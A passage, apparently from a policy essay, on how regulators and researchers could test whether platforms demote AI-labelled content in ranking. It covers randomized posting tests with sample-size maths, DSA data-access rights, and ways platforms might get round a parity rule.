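A regulator without access to a platform's systems could post clips to test whether the platform obeys a ban on using the AI label in ranking. It would prepare pairs of clips that are similar but not identical, because platforms filter duplicates, and randomly choose which clip in each pair gets the label. It would then post both at the same hour, from accounts with similar histories, and compare how many people the platform showed them to.

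The auditor should compare the first audiences that labelled and unlabelled posts receive, before viewers' reactions affect the ranking. A gap that appears later may mean that people dislike the label. A gap in the first audience has to come from the platform, although the cause may be a model that learned from reactions to older labelled posts rather than a deliberate penalty.

Reach varies so much between similar posts that the test has to be large. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of reach, which stops a few viral posts from swamping the rest. Suppose the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.5. About two thirds of posts then reach between 4.5 times fewer and 4.5 times more people than a typical post. The number of posts needed in each group is

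n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect, also as a logarithm. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of catching a real difference. For a 10% drop in reach, δ is ln 0.9, or −0.105, so

n = 2 × 7.85 × 2.25 / 0.0111 ≈ 3,200.

The test therefore needs about 6,400 posts in all. Detecting a 20% cut takes only about 710 posts per group, and a halving about 75, so a small study is enough to detect an exclusion like Snap's. Detecting a 5% cut takes about 13,400 per group.

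Good design reduces the number of posts needed. If the two clips in a pair tend to do equally well or badly, with a correlation of 0.5, about 1,600 pairs are enough for the 10% test. First audiences probably vary less in size than final ones, and if their standard deviation is 0.5, the auditor would need only about 350 posts per group.

Posting 6,400 clips still means running 64 accounts for 100 days at one clip a day each, which looks like a spam network to a platform's security team. Paying established creators to randomize which of their clips are labelled would avoid this problem and produce more realistic results.

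The unlabelled half of the test also causes problems. If the clips are realistic AI videos, leaving off the label breaks most platforms' rules and may break Article 50 in Europe. Meta would also limit the reach of any it caught, which could hide a penalty on the labelled half. Filmed clips work better, with a false AI label on half of them. Neither half would contain AI content for the detector to find, so any gap in reach would come from the label. The law would have to authorise the false labels, and the auditor should correct them afterwards.

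The same method can't show whether a platform is origin-blind, because an auditor can randomize labels but not whether a clip was made with AI. Generated and filmed clips differ in ways that viewers care about, so a gap in how they perform might reflect quality rather than the platform's treatment of AI content.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A regulator that tested ten platforms every quarter would run 40 tests a year and expect about two to show a gap where none existed. It should repeat any test that shows a gap before accusing the platform.

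### What internal logs add

An investigator with access to a platform's logs and models could run the label-flipping test described earlier on 10,000 recorded showings. Because the test compares each post with itself, the wide variation in reach between posts would not affect the result, and even a 1% penalty would be detectable.

An investigator with access to the logs can also find penalties that outside tests miss. For example, a platform could show both clips in a pair to 1,000 people, then cut the labelled clip's next audience by 20%. A comparison of the first audiences would show no difference. The investigator could compare later rounds for posts that got the same response in the first, and check the eligibility filters and payment rules. Design documents and records of past experiments might show whether someone chose a penalty or a model learned it.

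Article 40 of the DSA gives regulators some of this access to very large platforms. The European Commission, or the regulator in the country where the company is established, can demand the data it needs to check compliance. It can also make the company explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender systems. But regulators can use these powers only to monitor compliance with the DSA, so a parity rule in a separate law would need its own right of access. That law should also require platforms to keep old versions of their ranking models, because investigators can't reproduce a score without the model that produced it.

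Independent researchers have a narrower route. Since October 2025 they have been able to apply to a national regulator for non-public data if they show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against them. That might exclude a study of whether AI musicians get a fair share of recommendations. A study of whether demotion discourages people from labelling deepfakes is more likely to qualify, because the DSA lists the marking of deepfakes among those measures. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets, which would probably include its ranking formulas.

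Researchers can also get publicly accessible data, such as view and like counts, under a separate part of the article. This data would help them run the posting test on a larger scale, but it doesn't include scores.

### Ways around the rules

A platform could most easily evade such a rule by calling a penalty on AI content quality control. Spotify has described a filter that would raise the question of whether a platform was doing this. According to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026), the company said that "No single signal catches slop or spam on its own", so the filter combines listeners' engagement, upload patterns, metadata and the results of several outside AI detectors.

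Suppose, with invented figures, that a track needs 10 points to count as spam. It gets 4 for its upload pattern, 3 for low engagement and 1 for its metadata, so with 8 points it stays in recommendations. If the AI detector adds 3, the track is removed, while a human track with the same record would stay. The official reason would be spam, but suspected AI origin would have decided the outcome. A ban on penalising the label wouldn't cover this, but a full mandate would, and a regulator could enforce it by rerunning the filter without the detectors. If that restored a tenth of the 50 million tracks that Spotify filtered out of recommendations, five million would have lost their place because of suspected AI origin.

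Spotify could reply, probably correctly, that mass uploads are more likely to be spam when AI made them. Calling this content spam can also weaken a creator's right to an explanation, because Article 17 doesn't require platforms to give reasons for removing or demoting deceptive high-volume commercial content.

A platform can also put AI content at a disadvantage by boosting content verified as human. *Spotify's war on AI slop* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Spotify verifies human artists and has updated its recommender several times in six months to surface more music by human artists. If a service multiplied every verified artist's score by 1.25, the ranking would be the same as if it had multiplied everyone else's by 0.8. Meta's planned mark for camera photographs could be used in the same way. A rule against penalties will do very little unless it also covers bonuses for proof of human origin.

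Stand-ins for the AI label, such as clip length, are harder to police because a platform may have a good reason to use them. One check is to measure what the feature predicts among human-made posts alone. If eight-second clips hold viewers' attention less well even when people filmed them, the platform has a reason to rank them lower. If clip length predicts nothing among human-made videos but the ranker still penalises eight-second clips, it is probably using length to detect a particular video generator.

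Creators can also abuse rules that give labelled posts extra rights. If a rule only bars platforms from using the AI label in ranking, a spammer gains nothing by adding a false one. But if platforms had to justify every demotion of a labelled post and not of an unlabelled one, a content farm could label thousands of human-made clips as AI and demand an explanation for each. A guarantee of equal reach would be worse, because a false label could bring extra viewers. The DSA avoids this by giving the same right to reasons whether or not a post has a label. Lawmakers should keep it that way, since a false claim to have used AI is hard to disprove. The best evidence against it would be the original camera file, which is held by the person making the claim.
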